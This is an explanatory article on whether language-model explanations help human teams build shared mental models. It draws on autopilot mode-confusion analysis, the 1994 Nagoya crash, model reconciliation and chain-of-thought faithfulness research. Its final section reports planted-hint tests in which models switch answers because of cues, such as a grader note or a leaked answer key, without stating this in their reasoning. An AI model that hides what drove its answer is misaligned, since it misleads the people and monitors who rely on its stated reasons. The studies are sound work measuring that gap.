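# How far explanations from language models support shared understanding in human teams

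## What an explanation has to do for a team

A language-model teammate is a system built on a language model that does part of a team's interdependent work and communicates in ordinary language. Such systems merge data, write code, search records and draft plans alongside people, and they often give reasons for their output. Human-factors researchers have studied for decades what people need to know about each other and their machines to work together. Their concepts help to judge whether a team's human members can learn from a system's reasons how it reaches its answers and what it will do next, and whether that knowledge helps the team.

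Suppose a small team in a public health office forecasts hospital admissions for flu every week. Ruth, the analyst, is responsible for the forecast, and Owen maintains the data feeds. A language model merges the feeds and proposes changes. One Monday it recommends dropping the feed of pharmacy sales and explains that the feed has arrived late three weeks in a row and that the missing days lower the forecast. Ruth accepts the recommendation and tells Owen, who spends two days getting the pharmacy chain to deliver on time. Both now expect the model to use the feed again once the delays end, and to recommend dropping the laboratory feed if it starts arriving late.

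The recommendation alone would have been enough to settle this week's forecast, but two people are now planning next month's work around the reason given for it.

### Mental models, one person's and a team's

Ruth has acquired part of a mental model, a working picture of how something behaves that a person uses to predict it. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research on mental models. These models are simplifications, and many of their errors are harmless. For example, people press the clear key on a calculator far more often than they need to. Other errors can be harmful. The workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list (files that version-control software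 leaves out). That user may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company.

Knowing how a system behaves is different from knowing what is happening now. Ruth may know that the pharmacy feed is late today, which is a fact about the situation. If she also knows that the system proposes dropping late feeds, she has a model she can use to predict what it will propose in future cases. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly distinguishes displays of what a system is doing now from explanations, which look back at the logic behind an action. The committee expected that in fast-moving work, explanations would help mostly later, by improving people's mental models of the system.

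The extension to teams dates from the early 1990s, when Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas were looking for better ways to train them. A shared mental model consists of compatible pictures, held by the members of a team, of the task, the tools and each other. They proposed that each member carries as many as four:

- a task model of what the team has to do, such as a forecast by Wednesday noon, and what to do if the numbers look wrong
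- an equipment model of the technical systems and how they work, here the feeds and the forecasting software
- a team model of what one's teammates are like, including what they know and where they tend to slip
- an interaction model of who does what, who tells whom, and when

A language-model teammate belongs in both the equipment model and the team model, because it is software with a version number and characteristic faults, but it also has a role and answers questions. Its explanations can bear on any of the four mental models. Tong (2026) gives two examples in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. A warning that the system is over-sensitive to noise in a certain kind of data would improve the equipment model, and a note that a decision needs the human's ethical judgement would improve the team model.

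The pictures need to be compatible but not identical. Owen can do his job without understanding the statistics of the forecast, and Ruth can do hers without knowing how his scripts log in to the pharmacy chain's server. Their expectations only have to fit together where one person's work meets the other's. Andrews and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect any one member to have an accurate picture of a whole complex task. They describe separate measures for how well people know their own role, how well they know the others' roles, and whether at least one person holds each important piece of knowledge. In Jonker and colleagues' 2010 account, which the review discusses at length, two models are shared to the extent that they produce the same answers to the same questions.

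Agreement is enough for some things, such as which side people pass on in a corridor, but other questions have a right answer, such as what an aircraft's flight characteristics are or why the system dropped the pharmacy feed. Ruth and Owen agree completely about why it dropped the feed, but if the recommendation had another cause, they are both wrong. Jonker and colleagues left accuracy out of their definition, while Andrews and colleagues see good reasons to measure it alongside similarity. For explanations, accuracy is hardly optional, because a whole team can read the same fluent paragraph and adopt the same mistake.

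The review objects to work in robotics that treats a shared mental model as something one robot can possess, because the founding definitions make it a relation between members. Comparing members' answers to questions avoids having to settle whether the machine has a mental model, but a language model's answer may not match what it does. If Ruth asks what it will do with a late laboratory feed, she can only learn whether the answer is right by watching what happens when the feed is late. The review also found that, as of 2022, nobody had yet shown a quantitative link between any formulation of shared mental models for human-AI teams and better team performance.

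### Common ground and predictability

If Ruth and Owen had each worked out separately that the system drops late feeds, that would not be enough for them to coordinate on it, because neither could count on the other knowing. Common ground is what the parties to an exchange know that they both know. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) explains it with two people, Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting, and must also believe that they both expect it and that they both hold this belief.

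People build common ground in small steps as they talk. In an exchange that Clark reports, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. Unsure of the phrase, she repeats it as a question, and she answers no only after he confirms it. Both need to understand only well enough for the purpose at hand. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) treats common ground as continuing work in which people test what they think they share, update it, and repair it when it turns out to be faulty. An explanation is one step in that work, and conversation allows others. For example, Ruth can ask whether the same reasoning would apply to the laboratory feed, which she could not ask a printed manual.

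Clark doubts how far this goes with machines. A chatbot has no biography or profession, so a physicist talking to one has to wonder whether leptons are a safe topic. Current models can discuss leptons at length, so lack of knowledge is no longer the main obstacle, but people still mostly lack the usual grounds for guessing what a partner takes for granted, a shared past or a shared trade. They rely instead on what they know about people. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, observe that people often predict a colleague by considering how they themselves would think, and that this usually fails with machines. Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, add that natural language itself may encourage people to credit a model with human attributes. Ruth read one sentence about missing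 days and assumed that the model, like a sensible colleague, would reinstate the feed when it recovered, though nothing in the sentence indicated this.

Her guess matters because joint work depends on prediction. Klein, Woods and colleagues list mutual predictability among four basic requirements of joint activity, along with an agreement to work together, the ability to redirect one another, and common ground. When people's jobs depend closely on each other, they can plan their own actions only if they can foresee what the others will do. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues illustrate this with a convoy. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. If she turns down a series of side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and stop following her. He would have kept following if she had told him about the route beforehand.

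Members of skilled teams become predictable to each other through long practice. Organisations with high turnover make up for the missing practice with written procedures. A team has a turnover problem when its provider replaces the underlying model, even though the product's name and chat window may stay the same. *Ten Challenges* pointed out long before language models that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable.

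### Where the words come from

A language model calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. The system picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on numbers set inside the model during training and on the instructions and documents in the prompt. Liao and Wortman Vaughan point out two difficulties in forming a general picture of such a system. Picking a token can involve chance, so the same prompt may produce different answers on different days. Providers also update their models, often without making the details public. The process contains no written rule about late feeds that Owen could look up.

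The system produces the explanation by the same procedure as the recommendation. Unlike a gauge reading, the explanation is generated text, so it matters when the system generated it and from what.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its answer. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, a trace may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. The model computes each new token from the text before it, so a trace can influence the answer, though any particular sentence in it may not have done so. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace, shown to users in its place. A post-hoc explanation is a justification generated after the answer, so it cannot have influenced that answer.

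The National Academies define explanations as information about the rationale for a decision, generally given after it, and human colleagues mostly explain themselves that way too, so a late explanation is not in itself a fault. It becomes a problem when it can't draw on the reasoning that preceded the decision. By default, OpenAI's models released before GPT-5.6 don't carry reasoning from earlier turns into the next one. If Ruth asks such a system on Tuesday why it dropped the feed on Monday, it composes its reply from the visible conversation, without the reasoning that preceded the recommendation. From GPT-5.6 on, the default is to carry over whatever earlier reasoning is available.

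Users of current commercial products see little of the trace. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newest models return no reasoning text by default. On several of these models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only to developers who opt in. Its sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, is a chatty first-person paragraph that a reader could easily mistake for a colleague thinking aloud. These rules apply to the programming interfaces that other companies build on, and what a user sees depends on the product. Models with downloadable weights can be more open. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*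 notes that the company's gpt-oss model gives full access to its reasoning text.

Ruth's sentence about the pharmacy feed came after the recommendation, so it is a post-hoc explanation. She may be able to open a summary with one click. An experiment on full reasoning traces would test text she will probably never read.

### Four links between an explanation and a better team

Tong describes a causal chain from explanation to shared mental models, with mutual adaptation between person and machine in the middle. Four conditions must hold for the explanation itself to keep a team's understanding correct, and researchers test each one differently.

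1. The explanation reflects what drove the answer. The degree to which it does so is its faithfulness. Suppose the project folder contains an old memo in which Ruth's predecessor called pharmacy data worthless, and the memo tipped the recommendation. The feed really was late, lateness is a sensible reason, and it was still not the reason. Owen's two days bought nothing. Researchers can test this link on the model alone, with no human reader: they take the memo out, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation had mentioned it. Formal analysis adds the question of what an explanation could guarantee in principle for a given kind of system.

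2. The reader draws the right lesson from it. Perhaps lateness did drive the recommendation, but only because more than half the days were missing. Ruth concludes that any late feed will go. Experiments with readers catch this by showing people an explanation and asking them to predict the system's answer to a changed version of the question, a measure known as counterfactual simulatability.

3. The lesson improves joint action. Ruth could predict the system perfectly and gain nothing by it, for instance if Owen already checks every feed by hand. An explanation can also do harm by persuading her when it should not. The goal is appropriate reliance: accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Both halves need counting, because someone who accepts everything will look very good next to a system that is usually right. The National Academies warn that explanations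 may lead people to rely too much on automation even when they contain no meaningful new information. The evidence for this link comes from experiments in which people do a task together with a system, with and without its explanations, and the researchers score the joint result.

4. The lesson stays true over time. In March the provider replaces the model, and the new version keeps late feeds and fills the missing days with estimates. What Ruth learned in January was correct and no longer is. Mental models change slowly, and Andrews and colleagues report that inaccurate ones can be hard to correct. Studies of system updates test this link by comparing versions, for instance on update compatibility, the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. Field observation shows whether working teams notice the change.

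Good evidence for one link does not show that the others hold. A team may get excellent forecasts simply because the model is good and Ruth accepts its output. An unfaithful explanation may even support decent predictions for a while, if the stated reason happens to correlate with the real one. As long as the feed the memo disparages also arrives late, "it drops late feeds" will look like a sound rule. Once Owen fixes the delays, the system still leaves the feed out, and neither he nor Ruth knows why.

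## Formal analysis: explaining a fixed control law and explaining a language model

People worked alongside automation long before it could produce sentences. Much of that automation follows control laws, which are fixed rules that compute a machine's command from its measured state and its target. Engineers know these rules exactly, so they can work out what a person could predict from an explanation of one, and sometimes prove that the person's understanding will lead to wrong predictions.

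### One rule in one sentence

Take an altitude hold for a small aircraft. It commands 1 m/s of climb for every 20 m that the aircraft is below its target height, up to 5 m/s, and it commands descent in the same way when the aircraft is too high. If d is the height error in metres, the commanded rate is

v = d / 20, limited to between −5 and +5 m/s.

A teammate who has read that sentence can compute the response to any error. An error of 60 m gives 3 m/s. An error of 200 m would give 10 m/s, but the cap limits the command to 5 m/s. The teammate can also work backwards from a commanded climb of 2 m/s to find that the aircraft is 40 m low. If the aircraft follows its commands promptly, the teammate can predict the timing. From 200 m below the target, the first 100 m take 20 seconds. After a further t seconds, the remaining error is 100 × exp(−t/20) metres, which is about 5 m after one minute.

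The teammate also learns that the command does not depend on the time of day or on who set the target. Small errors in judging the height have little effect on the prediction, since an error of 1 m shifts the predicted command by at most 0.05 m/s. An engineer can check the sentence against the code, and the reader only has to divide by 20 to predict the command.

### Adding modes

A real autopilot switches between many control laws. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, call the part that does the switching the mode logic. It determines which modes, and so which laws, are active. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, lateral and vertical control, according to a Boeing report cited in Rosenkrans's *Autoflight Audit* (2008). Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* estimates that more than 80%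 of the code in modern automatic flight control systems is logical statements and the rest is equations, so most of what a pilot has to learn is about switching.

Mode confusion means acting on the belief that a machine is in one mode when it is in another. In an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots that Joshi and colleagues cite, 73% of respondents had at some time accidentally selected a wrong mode, and 61% agreed that the automation still sometimes surprised them. Boeing's research found that pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes, even though the display briefly highlights each one with a green box.

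A small example shows how confusion arises. Suppose the altitude hold has three modes. In CLIMB, the aircraft climbs at the rate set on a dial. In CAPTURE, it follows the control law above towards the target height. In HOLD, it stays level. Setting a target arms a stop. When the aircraft comes within 100 m of the target, if the stop is armed, the altitude hold automatically switches from CLIMB to CAPTURE and disarms the stop. It switches to HOLD when the aircraft reaches the target. Turning the rate dial always selects CLIMB.

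The pilot has a simpler mental model, in which the aircraft will stop at the target once there is one, and the dial only changes how fast it arrives. This model is correct for almost the whole climb.

An analyst can write both the machine and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which list the possible states and the rules for how each event changes the state. Here the machine has six possible states, given by its mode and whether the stop is armed. The mental model has two, because the pilot either expects a stop or doesn't, so there are at most twelve combinations. The two descriptions agree if the pilot expects a stop exactly when the stop is armed or the machine is in CAPTURE.

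A model checker, a program that explores such descriptions exhaustively, then runs the two together. It begins at the starting state, applies every event that could happen next, records each new combination and repeats. It ends when no new combinations turn up, or when it reaches one that breaks the agreement, in which case it prints the events that led there. For this machine the shortest such sequence has three events:

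| Event | Height | Mode | Stop armed? | Will the aircraft stop at 1,500 m? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb begins | 1,000 m | CLIMB | no | no | no |
| Pilot sets a target of 1,500 m | 1,000 m | CLIMB | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft comes within 100 m | 1,400 m | CAPTURE | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot turns the dial to 4 m/s | 1,440 m | CLIMB | no | **no** | **yes** |

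At 1,440 m the control law commands a climb of 3 m/s. The pilot finds that slow and turns the dial. The pilot still thinks the machine is flying to the 1,500 m target, but it is now climbing with no altitude limit. It passes the target after 15 seconds, and after a minute it is 180 m too high.

### What the method found in real autopilots

The example is simplified from one in Rushby (2002), *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. In a NASA study, airline crews flew realistic missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, adjusted the vertical-speed wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot switched itself into capture mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, the captain remarked "Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the stop at 5,000 feet had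 been disarmed was a display window that changed from "ALT" to blank.

Rushby described the autopilot's modes and a plausible mental model to a model checker, which produced this sequence in 0.24 seconds. Two other researchers had found the same flaw by hand and proposed a repair. With that repair in place, the model checker found a second surprise, and fixing that exposed a third. Only the fourth version matched the mental model in every reachable state. Rushby worked from a published description and did not know how closely it matched the real autopilot, so the result may not hold for the real system.

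A second case shows a firmer limit on explanation. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, and Degani and Heymann both analysed the autopilot of one of the most widely used airliner types. Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet and switches to its capture mode at 25,000. At 26,000 feet the pilot dials in a lower altitude. If the new altitude is 25,500 feet, the aircraft descends to it and levels off. If it is 24,500, the aircraft keeps climbing without limit. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which capture began.

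A pilot who has seen only the first outcome might conclude that the capture mode always flies to the new altitude, but this model fails at 24,500 feet. The training manual suggested instead that any value behind the aircraft leads to an unlimited climb, a model that fails at 25,500 feet. A crew experienced the first kind of failure in 1989. Air traffic control had cleared them to descend from 26,500 feet to 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing slowly until, at 28,500 feet, a controller asked for their altitude.

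Telling pilots the correct rule would not have been enough, because they could not see one of the inputs needed to apply it. Degani and Heymann point out that the height at which capture begins varies from climb to climb, and the display does not show it in advance or keep it afterwards. Rushby concludes that no mental model built on the information available to the pilot can accurately track this autopilot. The remedy has to be a better display or a different design.

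Pilots can safely ignore much of a machine's logic, so an explanation need not be complete, but it is hard to know which parts they can ignore. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) describes an attempt to find the simplest mental model with which a pilot could safely operate an Airbus A340 autopilot. Seven instructors and test pilots rated how important it was to know each condition in 268 possible mode changes. They agreed about some conditions and differed widely about others.

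Experts can also miss rare combinations of conditions, as happened with the A320. If the aircraft flew too fast in a descent, its autopilot switched to a mode that flew towards the selected altitude. On approach, crews set that altitude to the height they would climb to if they broke off the landing, which could be above them. If they then extended the flaps too early, the speed limit dropped below the aircraft's speed, and it began to climb when they expected it to descend. This happened several times in service before Airbus offered a different design.

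Even people who know a specification well may not be able to list all of its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues started with 19 known ways into one mode of a flight guidance system, and formal analysis raised the number to 21. Because the description was finite, the analysts could then establish that the list was complete.

### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causes in *Accident Investigation Commission Causes* (1996), and none was an autopilot malfunction.

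The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident, describes the sequence. At about 1,000 feet the first officer, flying by hand, accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which selects the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage the mode. The first officer instead engaged the autopilot with the go-around mode still active, and pushed the control column forward to descend back to the approach path.

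In most modes, a push of more than 15 kg would have disconnected the autopilot, but not in the landing and go-around modes. The push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail, while the autopilot tilted the whole horizontal stabiliser the other way to make the aircraft climb. The stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevators. Within about 20 seconds it had moved to its nose-up limit, and the pushing masked the effect. The stabiliser stayed at that limit after the crew disengaged the autopilot. When engine power then rose, the nose pitched up to more than 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

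The flight manual contained the relevant rule, including a caution that this kind of override could be hazardous in those two modes. But the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) found the manual confusing. The manual described the override as protection against a misbehaving autopilot and also forbade pilots to override one that was working normally, but gave no criterion for telling the two apart. The display could also mislead crews in a way the manual did not mention. If a crew selected a new vertical mode, "GO AROUND" disappeared, although part of the go-around function remained active until they changed the lateral mode too.

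One of the twelve causes was that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change and the override. Others included poor coordination between them and the lack of a warning about the stabiliser. The airline had also put off an available software modification that would have disconnected the autopilot when the first officer pushed. The commission thought the manufacturer's notice contributed a good deal to that decision, since it classed the change as recommended rather than mandatory and did not clearly explain the reasons for it. Three similar incidents had preceded the accident.

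So the fixed rule could be explained correctly in one sentence, but the crew did not get that explanation in a form they could use. To use it, they needed to recall it under stress and see which mode applied. The commission doubted that routine training could fully prepare crews for such situations and asked for a review of the autopilot's design.

### Explanation as the smallest correction

A manual describes the whole machine, but a teammate usually needs much less, often one fact that would make a puzzling action sensible. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) made this idea precise in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a paper in AI planning, the study of programs that search for sequences of actions to reach a goal. They treat an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the machine.

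Let R be the robot's model of the task and H the person's idea of that model. The robot has a plan that is the cheapest possible in R. The person finds it odd because a cheaper plan seems to exist in H. An explanation is a set of corrections, each of them true of R, that turns H into a new model H′. It is complete if

cost of the robot's plan in H′ = cost of the cheapest plan in H′.

The smallest set of corrections that achieves this is a minimally complete explanation.

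In their example, a robot has to carry a block to another room. Suppose the best plan is the one with the fewest actions. The robot picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down, which takes four actions. The person sees no need for tucking and would expect three. Correcting one fact in the person's model is enough: the robot can move only with its arm tucked. The best plan in that model is then the same as the robot's.

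The robot also has to lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm does this automatically, so the smallest explanation omits the torso requirement. If the robot later starts with its arm tucked but its torso raised, the person will expect it to set off at once, but it will lower its torso first. A correction that fully explains one plan can thus leave the person unprepared for another. The same paper defines a stricter kind of explanation, which can be longer but remains sufficient for its plan even if the person later learns more about the robot.

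A later study with nearly the same title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the idea on people in a mock search-and-rescue task. First, 22 participants played the robot and corrected a teammate's outdated map to justify a route. Most sent every difference between the maps, but most of those asked to use as little information as possible gave the minimal correction. Then 27 participants judged whether a robot's route was the best available, and those who asked for an explanation were mostly right. However, the maps were small, and the two models differed only in the map.

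In its original form, the theory makes the strong assumptions that the robot has the person's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the person can plan as well as the robot can. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) relaxes the first assumption. The robot proposes an explanation, the person responds, and the robot infers the person's model from the responses over several rounds. Optimality is also a problem, because no algorithm can always find the best plan for systems that combine discrete choices with continuous motion, such as a mode-switching autopilot. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that this task is undecidable.

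### Adaptive controllers and learned policies

Other systems fall between a fixed control law and a language model, and keep some of the properties that made the altitude hold easy to explain.

An adaptive controller adjusts its own constants as it runs, for instance when an aircraft carries a heavier load. Suppose the 20 in the altitude rule drifts to 15 between January and March. An error of 60 m then gives 4 m/s instead of 3 m/s. The form of the rule is still correct, so a display of the current constant would make the old explanation usable again. Without that display, the teammate is like the pilot who can't see where capture began.

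A learned policy is a function from measurements to commands, often a neural network, that a training procedure has fitted to data. It may be impossible to describe in a sentence, but if it takes only two measurements, such as height error and vertical speed, engineers can try 100 values of each and chart the resulting 10,000 commands. They can also approximate it with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, and researchers have run experiments in which people worked with teammates of that kind. Both methods are feasible because the inputs are few and have known meanings.

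### What changes with a language model

A language model with fixed weights is also a fixed function, mapping text to probabilities for the next token, but it lacks most of the properties that made fixed rules explainable.

There is no compact rule to state for a large language model, which has billions of constants where the altitude hold has two. Suppose Ruth sums up her forecasting system as "it drops late feeds". Her summary may hold over a wide range of cases, but nobody has established where that range ends. The sentence about the altitude hold included its limit, the cap at 5 m/s.

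A language model also has no list of modes. The software around it may have real ones, such as permission to edit files or access to the web, which its makers can list and display. Inside the model, behaviour can shift without any named switch. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, found that models in a random-generation task planned ahead only to a limited extent when responding to human prompts, and that this planning grew stronger as their own output accumulated in the context. The earlier conversation is like the height at which capture began, because it influences what happens next. The pilots could not see the capture height. Ruth can scroll up and read the conversation, but she doesn't have the rule that connects it to the next answer.

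The lack of modes also rules out the exhaustive search. Rushby could reduce an autopilot to a few states because only the mode changes mattered. Nobody knows a similarly small set of variables that would preserve the behaviour of interest in a language model. Searching the inputs directly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens, whereas model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states.

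A language model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. Suppose Ruth asks whether the pharmacy feed is still usable and Owen asks whether to drop it. They think they have asked the same question, but the model has received different tokens and isn't guaranteed to give matching answers. In the autopilot with the capture mode, a small change on the dial could also turn a descent into an endless climb. But this happened at a definite altitude, which an engineer could find and a display could show. A team has no comparable way to identify which changes in phrasing will change a model's answer.

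The system's output can also vary between runs on identical input. Suppose it recommends dropping the feed in 80% of runs. Ruth's best single prediction is then wrong one time in five, and if she and Owen each run it once, they get the same recommendation only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An accurate explanation would have to include these probabilities. Some providers let developers make a system always take the most probable token, which removes much of this variation but not the effect of wording.

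Finally, a language model's explanation is itself another generated output. The model produces a new explanation each time, and each may be right or wrong, with different errors. The sentence about the altitude hold came from an engineer who could read the rule, and it needed checking only once. The manual's account of the capture mode was wrong, but every pilot had the same account, so analysts could find the error and the publisher could correct it.

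The guarantee in model reconciliation depends on comparing the person's model with the robot's, but with a language model, nobody has a written model of the system to use in that comparison. When Ruth gets the explanation that the feed was late, she may be correcting her mental model with something that may or may not be true of the system. Experiments then have to test whether the stated reasons match the real ones, and a provider's update can make their results out of date.

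Formal methods can still be used to check the system around the model. Rushby deliberately left the description of the aircraft loose, allowing even physically impossible sequences of events. If a loose description never reaches a forbidden state, a more exact one won't either. An engineer could likewise assume that the language model may recommend anything at any moment, and check whether any sequence of events removes a feed without Ruth's approval. If none does, she and Owen could rely on that limit however the model behaves, but the check would not explain why the model recommends what it does.

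### What conversation can add

A control law is easy to explain partly because it leaves so much out. The formula for the altitude hold doesn't include the reason for flying at 1,500 m or whether the height sensor might be faulty. A language model can state such things in ordinary language, for example that it is aiming for the lowest average error over the next month, that it has assumed the pharmacy delays will continue, or that it is unsure whether the missing days were public holidays. If those statements are accurate, they may help Ruth more than a description of the mechanism would, because she can use the goal to anticipate choices in situations that no rule mentioned and can check whether the assumption holds.

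Follow-up questions may matter even more. At Nagoya, the first officer was pushing hard on a control column that resisted, and the explanation was in a manual. A system that could answer "why won't the nose go down?" might have supplied the one relevant fact. Questions also reveal what the person believes, which helps with the main practical obstacle to model reconciliation.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. The robot keeps explicit records of known objects, located objects and the conditions that each action requires. When a user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model matches the words to those records and finds the reason, for example that the robot has not located a green mug. The software also overwrites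 a record when the user disputes it, for example by replying that a microwave is open after the robot reports that it is closed.

The team tested this on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The explanations were correct in 100% of cases where the robot had failed to locate an object and in 79% of cases where an action's conditions were not met. Many errors came from obscure names in the robot's records. The records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the model sometimes took it for a bag. Adding a small dictionary raised the 79% to 92%. A model that saw only the camera image, without the robot's records, did considerably worse. The tests measured only whether the explanations were correct. Besch and colleagues leave to a future study whether the explanations help users understand the robot better.

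In this design, the language model translates between a person and a written model that the robot acts on. A user's correction therefore changes both the explanation and the robot's behaviour. Ruth cannot be sure that her corrections will do both. If she objects that the pharmacy feed is no longer late, her system may write a different explanation without changing whatever caused the recommendation.

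## Tests of whether stated reasoning matches what drove the answer

A language model has no written rule to compare its explanations against, so researchers add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether its stated reasoning mentions the addition.

### The planted-hint test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
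2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to C.
4. Read the reasoning trace that came with the new answer, and count whether it gives the professor's opinion as a reason.

The faithfulness rate is the number of traces that acknowledge the hint, divided by the number of answers that switched.

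Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions that included the professor's opinion, for a total of 5,976 runs. In 2,034 of them, the model switched to the answer the professor favoured. Another language model judged that 1,097 of those 2,034 traces (54%) gave the hint as a reason. This rate excludes the other 3,942 runs because they had no switch to acknowledge.

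A model's answers can vary between runs, so it may sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a way to train models to reason more faithfully, reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They found that planted features swayed models' answers and that the models' explanations rarely mentioned them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. Their study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reported that two models since replaced by newer ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints in 25% and 39% of their switched answers.

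Young used the same six kinds of hint. The table excludes one of them because it only reorders the options, which gives the model no text to acknowledge. The other five account for 2,490 hinted runs per model.

| Model | Answers that switched | Of these, trace gives the hint as a reason | Switched without acknowledgement, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 90% | 4% |
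| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 85% | 5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 81% | 8% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 75% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 75% | 12% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68% | 17% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 63% | 13% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 61% | 11% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 57% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56% | 17% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 40% | 15% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, matters most to someone in Ruth's position because it shows how often a hint changes the answer without her finding out. Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the lowest acknowledgement rate, but Qwen3.5-27B follows hints so much more often that it has more unacknowledged switches.

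Size predicted little. OLMo-3.1-32B and QwQ-32B have about the same number of parameters, and their rates differ by 25 percentage points.

When a hint made models switch answers, how often they acknowledged it also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 36% for a claim that they had given the suggested answer in an earlier conversation, 54% for the professor, 70% for an answer hidden in the question's metadata, 78% for a note about what the automatic grader expected, and 79% for an answer key obtained without authorisation. Young suggests that safety training encourages models to discuss rule-breaking openly but not deference to authority or to their own past answers. The experiment did not test that explanation.

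### Hints that arrive in files, and answers without the trace

Ruth's system would have found her predecessor's memo by opening a file, whereas most planted hints appear in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included a cue to the user's leanings. The cue appeared, with the same wording, in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. Some cues stated the preference outright, while others required the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

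A mention of the cue was not enough here. The trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose traces state the decision, then

share that follows the preference with no stated decision = F × (1 − V).

This share was higher for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points, which is unfavourable for a team whose system takes most of its information from files and feeds. All the models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. The researchers scripted the tool calls, and each model answered only once, so the gap between tool results and user messages may differ in size in longer work.

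Instructing models to attribute every piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the share rose for cues in the user's message, not because it fell for tool results.

These studies all examined full traces, which Ruth will probably never see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the traces with the visible answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. A keyword search gave the following result:

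| Where words related to the hint appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The extreme example is GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces contained such words in 93% of cases and whose answers never did. The search was crude because its keywords included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons. The prompts also asked for a choice between options, not a full account of the reasons. Even so, someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

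### What counts as a mention

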